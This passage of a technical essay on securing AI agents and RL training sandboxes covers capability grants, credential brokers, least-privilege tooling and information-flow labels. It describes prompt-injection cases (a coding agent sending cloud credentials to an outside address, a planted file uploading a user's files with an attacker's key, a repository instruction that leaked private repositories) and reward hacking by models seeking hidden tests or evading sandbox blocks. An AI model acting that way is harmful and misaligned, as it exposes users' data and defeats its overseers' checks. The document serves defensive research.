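  reward for this rollout               write once

sandbox (one grant per rollout, until it closes)
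  task description                      read
  its copy of the repository            read, write
  package mirror                        fetch, through the broker
```

Neither the sandbox nor the trainer now has access to the hidden tests. The trainer can add checkpoints but not delete old ones, so a fault cannot destroy the run's history.

The grader needs to be divided further because it runs code that the model wrote. If that code ran with all of the grader's rights, a patch could write its own reward. The grader should keep the reward grant and run the tests in a separate process that can reach only the repository and the tests. Under Capsicum, it would pass that process only the descriptors for those resources.

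Separate grants require much more administration. For Reflection's 100 million rollouts in four weeks, a system would have to issue roughly 41 sandbox grants a second, and about as many grader grants. People couldn't review each one, so they would review the template, and software would fill in the task, the rollout and the expiry time.

### Keeping secrets outside the sandbox

The sandbox's last grant goes through a credential broker, a program outside the sandbox that holds the real secret and either makes requests on the sandbox's behalf or issues it a weaker, temporary token. When the sandbox requests a package, job B's broker checks the request against the rollout's grant, adds the mirror's password and forwards the request to the mirror, so the password never enters the sandbox.

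Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in Claude Cowork, an agent that works on files on a user's computer. The agent's code runs in a virtual machine, while the user's credentials stay in the computer's own password store. The virtual machine gets a per-session token that has narrower rights and can be cancelled without affecting the credentials. Because the credentials never enter the virtual machine, they can't leak from it through an attacker, a careless user or the model itself.

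In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a prompt that looked routine. Its setup steps included an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network traffic could have stopped this reliably, because the instruction came from the user and did not look unusual.

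Even if a system withholds its own secrets, an attacker can supply one. Claude Cowork's network filter allowed traffic to Anthropic's own service, which the product needs. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and an attacker's key for that service. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload other files from the folder to the attacker's account. The filter allowed the upload because it checked only the destination.

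In a strict capability system, reading a file could not have given the agent access to the attacker's account. Here the key was a string, so the file could carry it, much as in Boebert's attack. Anthropic now has a proxy that accepts requests to the company's service only if they carry the virtual machine's own session token. The company also treats an allowed domain as a capability grant, because permission to contact a domain includes everything that anyone can do there. For job B, a package mirror that also accepts uploads therefore gives the sandbox a way to send data out.

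A broker is itself a deputy, because it has more access than the programs that use it. If it identifies a request only by a path, it can repeat the compiler's mistake, so it needs to tie every request to one rollout's grant. A broker is also usually new code, and Anthropic reports that the filter it had built itself failed while the established isolation software in its products held up.

### Where a right can end up

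The manifest lists the rights held at the start of a run, but programs can pass rights on, so a reviewer also needs to know who could hold them later. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) studied whether an algorithm can determine this. They combined the access matrix with a fixed set of commands that change it. Each command checks for certain rights in certain cells and, if they are present, adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. A right leaks when a command adds it to a cell that did not contain it. A matrix is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can leak it. Some subjects are allowed to give the right away but are trusted not to, so the reviewer removes them from the matrix before checking whether it is safe.

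Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide safety for every such system. In their proof, the matrix imitates a Turing machine, a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each subject represents one square of the tape, and a right called "own" links it to the next. A subject's rights over itself record the symbol on its square and, if the machine is reading that square, its current state. Each command carries out one move and creates a new subject when the machine needs more tape. The right that represents the machine's final state leaks if and only if the machine reaches that state, and no algorithm can predict this for all machines.

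Miller and Shapiro complain that people often take this to mean that safety can never be decided. Harrison and colleagues gave an algorithm that decides safety for systems in which each command performs only one operation, although they considered such systems unrealistic. Tripunitara and Li later found an error in the proof of how hard this restricted problem is, which they describe in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*. Safety is also decidable if no command creates anything, but the computation may be too slow to be practical.

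The take-grant model fixes the rules instead of allowing arbitrary commands. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* notes that, in the same year, Jones, Lipton and Snyder showed that safety in their system can be decided in time proportional to its size. Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* draws the system as a graph with an arrow for each set of rights. A subject with the "take" right over another node may copy any right that node holds, and a subject with the "grant" right over a node may give it any right the subject has. Subjects may also create new objects and give up their own rights.

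These rules can move a right against the direction of an arrow. Suppose job B's trainer has "grant" over both the grader and the sandbox, because it passes them references to files. Only the grader may read the hidden tests. If the programs cooperate, that right can still reach the sandbox:

1. The trainer creates a mailbox with "take" and "grant" over it.
2. The trainer gives the grader "grant" over the mailbox.
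3. The grader puts its right to read the hidden tests in the mailbox.
4. The trainer takes the right out and gives it to the sandbox.

In general, subjects linked by "take" or "grant" arrows, in either direction, can share every right that any of them holds. Bishop calls such a group an island. A right can also pass between islands through passive objects if the arrows along the way form certain patterns. The test is fast because an algorithm only has to look for these connections.

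A reviewer can rule out the mailbox route in two ways. One is to treat the trainer as trusted and remove it from the graph, which is reasonable only if its code never passes rights on in this way. The other is to let the trainer exchange only data with the grader and the sandbox, sending the patch as text rather than as a reference. The graph then has no "take" or "grant" arrows between them, so the sandbox can never obtain the right to read the tests. The program that issues the grants must still be trusted, because it can issue any of them. If the grants are bearer tokens, the sandbox could still obtain that right, because a token can also be sent as text.

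Information can flow even where rights cannot be passed. Bishop adds rules for tracking these flows, one of which covers a subject that reads from one place and writes to another. The grader reads the hidden tests and writes a reward to the trainer, and the trainer sends the sandbox commands generated by a model trained on those rewards. Applying the rule twice shows that information could flow from the tests to the sandbox, although the sandbox has no right to read them. This path cannot be closed in Job B because the model learns from the reward.

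## Least privilege for a job that chooses its own steps

Job B's manifest lists what each sandbox may read, write and reach, so someone first had to decide what the task needs. For an ordinary program, that decision can start from the code. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an Android app, whose developer builds it for a fixed set of purposes and lists the permissions it needs. A reviewer can check that list against the code. An agent has no such code, because the model in effect writes a new program for every task. That program can be any sequence of commands, so nobody can work out a minimal set of rights by reading the software that runs the model.

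Their example is a browser agent that a user asks to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing code. The agent needs permission only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent should lose permission to write. But by then its context may contain text written by strangers, and instructions in that text could influence a policy predicted from the context. Clearing the context avoids this risk but also discards what the agent has learned.

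Ordinary programs pose a similar problem. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, cites a 2003 argument by Schneider that the least set of privileges is not computable in general. Administrators still confine programs, because they can limit a program's effects without predicting its steps. The owner of an agent's task can likewise limit which tools the agent uses, what arguments it passes to them and how long its access lasts. For example, a model can't contact a server that its network blocks, whatever program it writes.

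This reply works if the owner knows which effects the task requires. Often the owner does not, for instance when a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that arrives in an email. Even a fully specified task may have no single smallest grant. Let M(s) be the set of operations that permission s authorises. A grant F, which is a set of permissions, then authorises

A(F) = the union of M(s) over all s in F.

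A task T is a set of operations. The grant is sufficient for T if it authorises every operation in T, that is, if T ⊆ A(F). It is minimal if no other sufficient grant authorises only a proper subset of A(F).

Xu computed the minimal grants from the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. About 30 to 33 percent of the tasks for Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office and directory services, had several minimal grants, none of which contained another. For Google the figure was 3.2 percent. An agent that needs to read project metadata in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, can use a permission that covers 286 operations, 144 of which change something, or one that covers 565, 61 of which change something. The better choice depends on whether the owner worries more about disclosure or damage. Xu generated the tasks from the structure of the tables, so the percentages may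 not match what deployed agents encounter.

### Where access can be narrowed

An owner can narrow an agent's access at several levels, from the tools it can see to the access it can pass on. The table gives an example of each level for job B's sandbox.

| Level | What a rule limits | Possible rule for job B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | The tools that the model can see | A shell and an editor, but no tool for sending messages |
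| Invocation | The calls that may run | Downloads from the package mirror, but no uploads |
| Argument | The values in a call | Any package except later releases of the library that the model has to repair |
| Data | What a permitted call returns | The repository's history up to the bug, without the later fix |
| Delegation | What the agent may pass on | Programs that the model starts stay in the sandbox and receive no new credentials |

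*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) treats every tool an agent can see as temporary authority. An agent that only has to summarise an email doesn't need to see a tool for sending one. The method reveals a risky tool only if it lies on a shortest path to the goal and the system has established certain facts, such as that the user confirmed the recipient. In a controlled benchmark, this eliminated unauthorised exposure of high-risk tools and still let the agent finish tasks that required them. The protection failed when text in an email could set the fact "recipient confirmed", so only trusted steps may set such facts. Iyer and Babu also count the tasks that fail because a necessary tool never appeared, since a filter that hid every tool would otherwise get a perfect safety score.

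Most online services don't grant access one call at a time. They use OAuth, a protocol that lets a user authorise an application to act on their account, with permissions called scopes. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that scopes cover kinds of operation and cannot express the particular operation that a task implies. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) give an example from the code-hosting service GitHub. An agent that summarises one repository's open issues needs two read-only tools, but a common type of access token gives it roughly 40, including 16 that can make changes, for every repository the user can access. Parkinson et al. cite a reported attack in which a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent with such access to publish its user's private repositories.

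Rules on arguments only help if the arguments have a clear meaning. A shell command can contain a whole program, so a rule that blocks the download tool `curl` does not stop a Python script from opening the same connection. Similarly, a rule about a browser agent's mouse clicks does little to limit their effects. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system, ceLLMate, that applies its rules to the web requests the clicks produce. Job B can likewise run any command inside the sandbox, with its requests checked at the mirror, where each one specifies a package and a version.

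The data level matters because a permitted read can return more than the task needs, and the returned data may need a label that limits its later use. At the delegation level, *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) argues that permissions that seem harmless individually can combine across agents. Parisel draws an arrow from agent U to agent V if their combined permissions span enough of the organisation to matter and either they can communicate directly or U can write something that V reads. In job B, such an arrow could run from the sandbox to the grader, which reads the patch and has access to the hidden tests.

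### Deriving the permissions

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) computes permissions from an agent's plan. It groups tool calls by the OAuth scopes that allow them and ranks a scope as broader if it covers more tools. It then solves an integer program, an optimisation problem with whole-number variables, to find the smallest set of permissions that covers every call in the plan. The user approves any permission the agent doesn't already have. MiniScope keeps the user's credentials away from the agent and checks every call against the approved set.

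The calculation was more reliable than asking a language model to choose the permissions. Proprietary models found the optimal set in 70 to 83 percent of cases and open-source models in 20 to 34 percent. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites another study in which frontier models left out permissions the task required and granted ones it did not use. Making such a model more cautious would correct only one of these errors. MiniScope avoids both errors to the extent that the plan is right, but the untrusted agent writes the plan. MiniScope also cannot stop unwanted calls within an approved scope. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it asked for confirmation in 18 to 60 percent of cases, depending on the type of user.

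Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, go down to the level of arguments. A Progent policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid a tool call depending on its arguments, and the system blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first policy, P, from the user's request. As the agent works, the model proposes updated policies, P′. A solver, a program that decides logical formulas, then checks whether

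A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

where A(P) is the set of calls that P allows. If so, the update only narrows access, and Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise it needs approval.

Suppose the user asks the agent to follow the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The tasks on the list are to summarise recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a messaging service. The model proposes adding tools for reading emails and posting to Slack, and someone has to approve this expansion. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model limits posts to that name. This restriction needs no approval. If one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the agent may try to obey it, but no rule in the policy allows the call.

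On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 percent without much effect on ordinary tasks. Progent approved every expansion automatically in that experiment, so the result does not test the solver's guarantee. The improvement came from the policies the model wrote. The initial policy without updates reduced the rate to 2.5 percent. The rate fell to zero when people reviewed the initial policies and the expansions, which were 6 percent of updates.

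Approval is a weak point in both systems. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93 percent of permission prompts. In their proposal, elastic least privilege, an agent starts with a small baseline of access and can temporarily obtain more within an envelope that its owner has set. Each extension expires after a fixed time and uses up a budget that refills gradually. The price rises with the power of the operation (they suggest 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering) and as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination. If the agent already has a fraction φ of the properties in such a combination, the price is multiplied by

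s = 1 / (1 − φ).

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa would forbid any session from combining untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel to the outside. An agent with one of these properties pays 1.5 times the basic price, an agent with two pays three times, and the system refuses any request that would add the third. A property counts until the session ends, even after the access expires, because the model may still have the data in its context. In job B, the sandbox reads untrusted repository text. If the package mirror counts as an outside channel, the job already has two of the three properties (φ = 2/3), and the rule would refuse access to the hidden tests at any price. They present this as a research agenda and have not tested whether agents would respond sensibly to the prices.

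### Whether models choose the narrower tool

Even a careful grant of permissions usually leaves the model some choice. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models choose tools with more access than they need. Each of the 544 scenarios in their benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has a task and six tools. Any of the tools can complete the task, but three have more access than the task needs. For example, an agent can change an employee's manager through the normal personnel system or by overwriting the database directly. The agent has up to five turns, and the narrower tools can fail with temporary errors unrelated to permissions. The main measure is the share of scenarios in which the model uses a broader tool before trying all three narrower ones.

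Six of the eleven models started with a broader tool than necessary in more than 30 percent of scenarios. The rate was 64.9 percent for Alibaba's small model Qwen3-8B, and below 10 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Errors made the use of broader tools more common. GPT-5.2 started with a broader tool in only 5 scenarios, but switched to a broader tool in 13 scenarios after trying one narrower tool and in 35 after trying two.

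Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce its use of broader tools. It cut one Qwen model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9 to 6.7 percent, but the model's use of broader tools rose from 50.4 to 60.7 percent. Yang and colleagues had more success with training that rewarded completing the task with the narrower tools, which reduced Qwen3-8B's use of broader tools to 27 percent.

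A simpler idea is to tell the model how much access each tool has. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same scenarios on eight models. They added a label such as "administer, cost 9/10" to each tool's description, an instruction to follow least privilege, or both. The first call to each narrower tool always failed and the second always worked. In the table, the first four columns of figures give the percentage of scenarios in which the model used a broader tool too early, and the last column gives the percentage it completed without any broader tool.

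| Model | No help | Labels | Instruction | Both | Completed safely, no help → both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6 | 40.6 | 29.8 | 16.2 | 6.4 → 12.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 | 19.1 | 9.9 | 2.9 | 18.8 → 51.1 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 3.9 → 30.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 50.9 → 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 11.9 → 20.0 |

Labels with irrelevant information, such as response times, did not reduce the rate for any model, so the effect came from the information about access. But access labels alone mostly changed the order in which models tried the tools. In one scenario, Qwen3.5-397B without labels or the instruction tried one narrower tool, got an error and switched to a broader one. With labels, it tried all three narrower tools once before switching. With labels and the instruction, it repeated the first call, and the second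 attempt worked. Claude usually tried each narrower tool once, then stopped and reported the failure, which explains its low completion rate.

Both studies simulated the tools and used models that are no longer the newest, so the percentages may not hold for current systems. Xu's experiment set an easier task, because it gave six frontier models a complete list of sufficient grants and asked them to choose the one with the least additional authority. They chose a minimal grant in 99 percent of 1,708 decisions. In 22 percent, though, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures of risk and better on at least one, which a score based only on whether a grant is minimal would not show.

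Job B's reward depends only on the hidden tests, so it doesn't penalise a model for using more access than it needs. If a tool with broader access helps the model solve more tasks, training will probably make the model use it more often. The safest remedy is to leave that tool out of the sandbox.

### When job B's grants are wrong

Granting too much access increases the harm a mistaken or manipulated model can do. For example, if the package mirror accepts uploads, a rollout can publish a package that other rollouts install.

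Granting too few permissions also affects what the model learns. Suppose a coding task requires a package that the rules block, and the model makes eight attempts. GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method that Yang and colleagues used, compares each attempt's reward with the group average. If all eight attempts fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. If one attempt succeeds by getting around the block, the average is 1/8. The difference is then 7/8 for that attempt and −1/8 for the others, so training reinforces evading the restriction.

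If a language model wrote a new policy for every rollout, as in Progent, two attempts at the same task could have different permissions, which would partly account for any difference in reward. People also could not approve requests for more permissions when dozens of sandboxes start every second. It therefore seems better to derive one policy per task before training, keep it fixed for the whole run and refuse all such requests automatically. The team can check each policy by running the reference solution under it. Because the model may find a different valid solution that needs another package, the team should also log refused requests and review them between runs. If the same request recurs in many attempts at one task, the policy may be too narrow, or the model may have learned to look for a way out of the sandbox.

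### What NIST asks of developers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes least privilege and information-flow control in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. Control AC-6 limits users, and the processes that act for them, to the access their assigned tasks require. Optional additions include regularly reviewing privileges and logging privileged operations. Control AC-4 requires the organisation to enforce approved rules on where information may flow within a system and between connected systems. One optional addition bases these decisions on labels attached to the data.

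In August 2025, NIST proposed a set of overlays, which are selections of these controls adapted to a particular use. They cover generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and the work of AI developers. An organisation using the controls has to define the tasks and the flow rules itself. For job B, the developer would have to write down separate tasks for the trainer, the sandbox and the grader, and justify each right in the manifest by one of those tasks.

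## Following labels through an agent's tool calls

A fixed policy for job B's sandbox treats a request to the package mirror the same way whatever the model has read. Information-flow control can make the decision depend on what the model has read. Every file and tool result carries a label, the agent's later actions inherit it, and the system checks the inherited label before an action takes effect. An analyst can often trace how data reaches an output in an ordinary program, but nobody can reliably trace what happens to data inside an agent's language model.

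### One label for the whole context

An agent's context is the text the model receives before each step, which includes the task, its own earlier commands and their results. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives each item a label that lists who may read it and marks whether its source is trusted. Anything derived from several items gets the join of their labels, which means it may go only to people on all their lists and counts as trusted only if every item does. Because the model reads its whole context before it writes a command, the command gets the join of all the labels in the context.

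*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes tracking labels through language models as an open problem, and this join is currently the only safe assumption. Even passages that the model seems to have ignored get at least a little weight from attention, the mechanism that weighs earlier text when the model picks its next word. *Sightline* (2026) adds that a passage with very little weight, or one whose removal changes nothing, can still decide the output. Any method that drops labels may therefore miss a flow, but keeping them all leads to label creep.

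Some researchers accept that risk in exchange for fewer restrictions. *GIF* (2026) slightly changes a passage's numerical representation and measures how far the model's output shifts. Another method, by Siddiqui and colleagues as described by Costa and colleagues, estimates which messages influenced an answer, then regenerates the answer from those messages alone. The other messages can affect the new answer only by influencing which messages are kept.

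### A rollout in four steps

Suppose job B's repository belongs to a client, and only the client and the company may read it. The package mirror is inside the company, but when it doesn't have a package, it forwards the request to PyPI, the public package collection. The policy, which follows one in *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), allows a request to leave the company if the context is trusted or if the recipient may read everything in the context.

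| Step | What the model does | Label of the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Receives the team's task description | Trusted, public |
| 1 | Reads the client's source files | Trusted, private |
| 2 | Installs a package that the mirror has, and reads its documentation, which strangers wrote | Untrusted, private |
| 3 | Runs the visible tests and writes a patch | Untrusted, private |
| 4 | Requests a package that the mirror would have to fetch from PyPI | Request refused |

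The system refuses the last request because the context is untrusted and PyPI isn't allowed to read the client's code. The model chose the package name, so the name could contain a piece of the code, and the documentation could have included an instruction to put it there. Most such requests would be harmless, but they carry the same label as the harmful ones. If the model had asked for both packages at step 2, before reading the documentation, both requests would have succeeded.

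The patch also gets the label "untrusted, private", even if the model wrote it without using anything from the package.

### Robust declassification

After step 1, the policy lets the model send a request outside even though its context contains private code. This exception is a form of robust declassification, which allows a release that breaks the confidentiality rule only if no untrusted data could have influenced it. For example, a user may ask an agent to send a private report to an outside lawyer. If the agent has read only trusted material, sending the report is presumably what the user wants. Once the agent has read a stranger's email, that email could have prompted the same action, so the system blocks it.

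Costa and colleagues justify the exception by assuming that releases from a trusted context are intentional. Without the exception, an agent could never send private data to a new recipient, even when its user asked it to. But the exception does not protect against a model that leaks data by mistake or because leaking it helps finish the task.

### Planning before reading

One way to keep labels from rising is to choose the agent's actions before it reads anything untrusted. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this with two language models. The planner sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a Python program to carry out the task. The other model, which has no tools, extracts values from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the interpreter attaches to each value a record of its sources and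 permitted readers, and can check that record before a tool call.

This guarantees control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent makes only the tool calls already in its plan. Untrusted text can still determine which branch of the plan runs or what a summary contains.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on a version of the AgentDojo benchmark in which a coordinating agent delegates work to specialised agents. They switched off the checks on readers and sources so that the results wouldn't depend on which policies they chose. Across five models, CaMeL reduced the average share of successful attacks from 12.9 to 0.2 percent. On a separate benchmark of professional tasks without attacks, it reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

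A coding task fits this design poorly. Job B's model has to read an error message before it can decide which file to open next. Costa and colleagues call such tasks data dependent, because no single sequence of tool calls solves them for every input.

### Holding results in variables

Costa and colleagues' own system, FIDES, lets the model plan as it goes but hides some of what its tools return. If a result would raise the context's label, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents. To send three emails to a colleague, for example, the model needs only the name of the variable that contains them.

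If the next step depends on a variable's contents, the model can have a second model without tools read the variable and answer in a fixed format. For example, if the agent has to add a meeting to the calendar when an email asks for one, the second model answers yes or no. FIDES adds the answer's type to its label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no while still rejecting untrusted free text. One bit is too little to carry an instruction, but an attacker can still choose its value.

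FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which covers data that the agent copies or computes with but not what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of tools. Costa and colleagues consider noninterference, a stronger guarantee, too restrictive because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible tool call after a tool had read something private. *SPA* (2026) also tracks these implicit flows, by adding the label of the conditions under which a step runs. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a probabilistic form of noninterference for agent programs, but the proof does not cover what an observer could learn from whether a program finishes.

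On AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent using GPT-4o. With FIDES and its policy checks, none succeeded, excluding three cases that Costa and colleagues judged the benchmark had scored wrongly. Without attacks, FIDES completed about 50 percent of tasks on average across four simulated workplaces. The ordinary agent completed 42 percent under the same checks and 84 percent without them. Hiding results therefore recovered only a small part of the task completion lost to the checks, although the gain over the ordinary agent was larger with the reasoning model o1. The experiment did not use fixed-format answers, so it provides little evidence of how well they work.

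### Typed programs

In *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), the agent writes programs in Haskell, where a program's type also describes its permitted effects, such as writing files. The paper's system, ELBA, checks the type before running the program. If the type permits no file access, for example, ELBA rejects a program that contains a command to delete files and returns the error to the model, which tries again.

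ELBA tracks information flow with LIO, an existing Haskell library that gives each running computation a current label. Reading data raises the label, and LIO stops the program if it then tries to write somewhere the label doesn't allow. An agent can keep its own label low by starting a second agent in an isolated block and receiving the result sealed. Unlike CaMeL's reading model, which has no tools, the second agent may use tools as long as its own label permits each call.

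Zhou and colleagues prove that any property the type system enforces on all accepted programs also holds when those programs call agents. Their proof treats the model as an arbitrary source of programs, with no assumption about its intentions.

One experiment compared ELBA with CaMeL on the 21 tasks in AgentDojo's simulation of Slack, using four models from 2026. Without label policies, ELBA completed 14 to 18 tasks and CaMeL 13 to 17, depending on the model. With policies, ELBA completed 8 to 10 and CaMeL 4 to 6. ELBA took about three times as long, mainly because it calls the model again whenever new data affects the next step.

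All four models resisted every standard attack even without the policies, so these attacks could not be used to test whether the policies worked. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated a worst case by making any agent that read an attack follow its instructions. Up to 42 percent of these attacks succeeded without the policies, and none succeeded with them. However, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from between 67 and 76 percent without the policies to between 40 and 48 percent with them.

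### Labels in the shell

Job B's model mostly works through a shell, where one command can start a script that opens hundreds of files. Its effects are hard to predict from the text of the command, so Flowsh, the system in Kim and colleagues' paper, watches the command as it runs. A monitor in the Linux kernel records every file that the command opens, and a proxy records every server it contacts. For a command c, Flowsh calculates the label

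label(c) = label(context) ⊕ label(f₁) ⊕ … ⊕ label(fₘ) ⊕ label(e₁) ⊕ … ⊕ label(eₙ),

where f₁ to fₘ are the files and e₁ to eₙ the servers. Opening a file counts as reading all of it. If the monitor misses a record, Flowsh assigns the most restrictive label.

The proxy checks each network request before sending it, because a sent request cannot be undone. Flowsh keeps changes to files in a temporary layer until the command ends, then applies them if the policy allows it. It stores the final label with each changed file, where the agent's commands cannot alter it, so the restriction still applies when another session opens the file. Any file change or request that breaks the policy needs a person's approval.

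Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks and on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, running each task three times. In the attacks, the attacker completely controlled the model's output once the model had read the planted text. The table shows the results with nobody available to approve anything. The standard sandbox allows only commonly used servers and protects certain files, while the strict one allows only package collections and blocks all file changes. Simple tracking labels the agent's context but does not look inside shell commands.

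| System | Office tasks completed | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 94.1% | 77.9% | 51 of 51 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 64.8% | 3 of 39 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 2.2% | 0 of 39 |
| Simple tracking | 35.3% | 21.3% | 0 of 32 |
| Flowsh | 58.8% | 61.8% | 0 of 40 |

With an ideal approver, Flowsh completed 88.2 percent of the office tasks and 67.8 percent of Terminal-Bench. It requested 1.2 approvals per completed office task and 0.4 per completed Terminal-Bench task, compared with 6.7 and 9.7 for an unrestricted shell that requested approval whenever it could not guarantee safety. Completed runs took 17 to 34 percent longer than in the unrestricted shell. Flowsh ends all of a command's processes when the command finishes, which caused 21 Terminal-Bench failures on tasks that needed a process such as a server to keep running.

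Job B would probably do worse than the Terminal-Bench result suggests. Kim and colleagues labelled all the benchmark's task files as trusted and public, and package collections as trusted, so no request could expose private data and installing a package did not lower the context's trust. In office tasks that combined untrusted and private data, as the rollout above does, Flowsh completed only 6 of 27 runs without approvals. Labelling package collections as trusted would help, but it is risky, as the tampered LiteLLM release shows.

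### What carries over to training

These four systems were designed for deployed agents, which may encounter instructions that an attacker has planted. Job B encounters such text too, in repositories and packages. But even without an attacker, its model may look for the hidden tests because finding them would raise its reward.

CaMeL's planning offers no protection if the model in training writes a plan that searches for the tests, because the interpreter carries out any plan that came from a trusted request. Checks on an action's effects are better suited to training because they run outside the model and do not depend on its goals. The strongest evidence for this is Zhou and colleagues' proof and Kim and colleagues' attacks, in which the model's output was entirely hostile.

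These checks need a stricter policy than robust declassification, which would let job B's model send private code outside as long as it had read nothing untrusted. Kim and colleagues suggest removing this exception when the concern is the model's own conduct, such as cheating to get a reward, and warn that this may mean more approvals and fewer completed tasks. Denning's rule leads to the same policy, because a model trained on untrusted text is itself untrusted, and so is everything it writes. The exception would then apply only if someone had tested the model and vouched for it. Job B changes the model's weights after every batch, which is too often to repeat the tests each time.

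The results for completed tasks are less informative about training. The relevant ones are those without approvals, because nobody can answer requests from dozens of new sandboxes a second, but none of the models had trained under these restrictions. A model trained under them might learn to request packages before opening private files, and so complete more tasks. It might also learn to pass information through channels the labels don't cover, such as the order of its tool calls.

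The network check would also add less in job B than in an office assistant, because the manifest already limits the sandbox to the package mirror. In Kim and colleagues' test without approvals, a fixed list of servers and protected files blocked 36 of 39 attacks and let the agent finish more tasks than Flowsh did. But the labels also record what each rollout has read, and training depends on that record more than deployment does.

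### When rollouts become training data

When a rollout ends, job B deletes the sandbox but keeps the transcript. The trainer uses the transcript to update the weights, and the team may keep it for training other models. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of command-line agents, describes selection, validation and filtering as the usual steps in turning rollouts into training data.

If the labels exist only inside the sandbox, the trainer receives the transcript as the company's own data, with no sign that it contains a client's code or a stranger's instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated a similar failure between agents. They gave three agents their own copies of CaMeL and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. The first agent read the database, and the second included a summary of the results in its request to the third. The third agent's planner treated the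 whole request as trusted and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. Each agent followed its own rules, but the label was lost when the text passed between agents. When the researchers sent instructions and data separately and kept the labels on the data, no attack in their benchmark succeeded.

Many reinforcement-learning systems already mark where each token in a transcript came from, for a different reason. *VeriGraph* (2026) and *QwenGyre* (2026) both train the model only on tokens that it wrote itself and exclude the tool results. This may seem to remove the client's code from training, but it does not. In a simplified form, the update from one rollout is proportional to

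A · Σ ∇ log P(yₜ | cₜ),

where the sum covers the tokens yₜ that the model wrote, cₜ is everything before yₜ in its context, and A shows how the rollout's reward compares with the average. Excluding a tool result removes its tokens from the sum, but they remain in cₜ and so still affect the update. The model may also have copied them into its patch, and then they are in the sum as well.

By Denning's rule, the new weights must carry the join of the old weights' label and the labels of all the rollouts in the batch. Suppose 1 percent of rollouts read private code and a batch contains 512 rollouts chosen at random. The probability that at least one of them read private code is 1 − 0.99⁵¹², or about 99.4 percent. The first update would almost certainly make the weights private for the rest of the run. If the private code came from several clients, none of them could use the model, just as no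 customer could use job A's filter.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) describes two acceptable ways to handle private training data. Developers can leave it out or restrict the resulting model to people with permission to see the data. Job B's team can choose between these only if it knows which rollouts are private.

### Storing labels with transcripts

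The team would have to store a record like this one with every step of a rollout:

```
rollout 48213, step 2
  text sent to the model    digest of the exact request
  files opened              parser.py, config.toml (client's repository)
  servers contacted         package mirror: dateparse 2.1
  label before the step     trusted; readers: client, company
  label after the step      untrusted; readers: client, company
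```

Labeling each step lets the team use the early part of a rollout even if the model later read something private. However, the reward for those early steps still depends on how the rollout ended, so the reward needs the final label.

The sandbox service has to write the record while the command runs, because an agent's ordinary logs may show only that the model ran the tests, and not which files the tests opened. *AgentTrails* (2026) reconstructs the origin of data from such logs afterwards, which helps people understand and reuse past runs. The record also has to be stored where the model's commands can't change it, even with administrative rights. If the trainer received rollouts over the network, storing labels only with files, as Flowsh does, would not be enough, and the message that delivers a rollout would have to include its labels.

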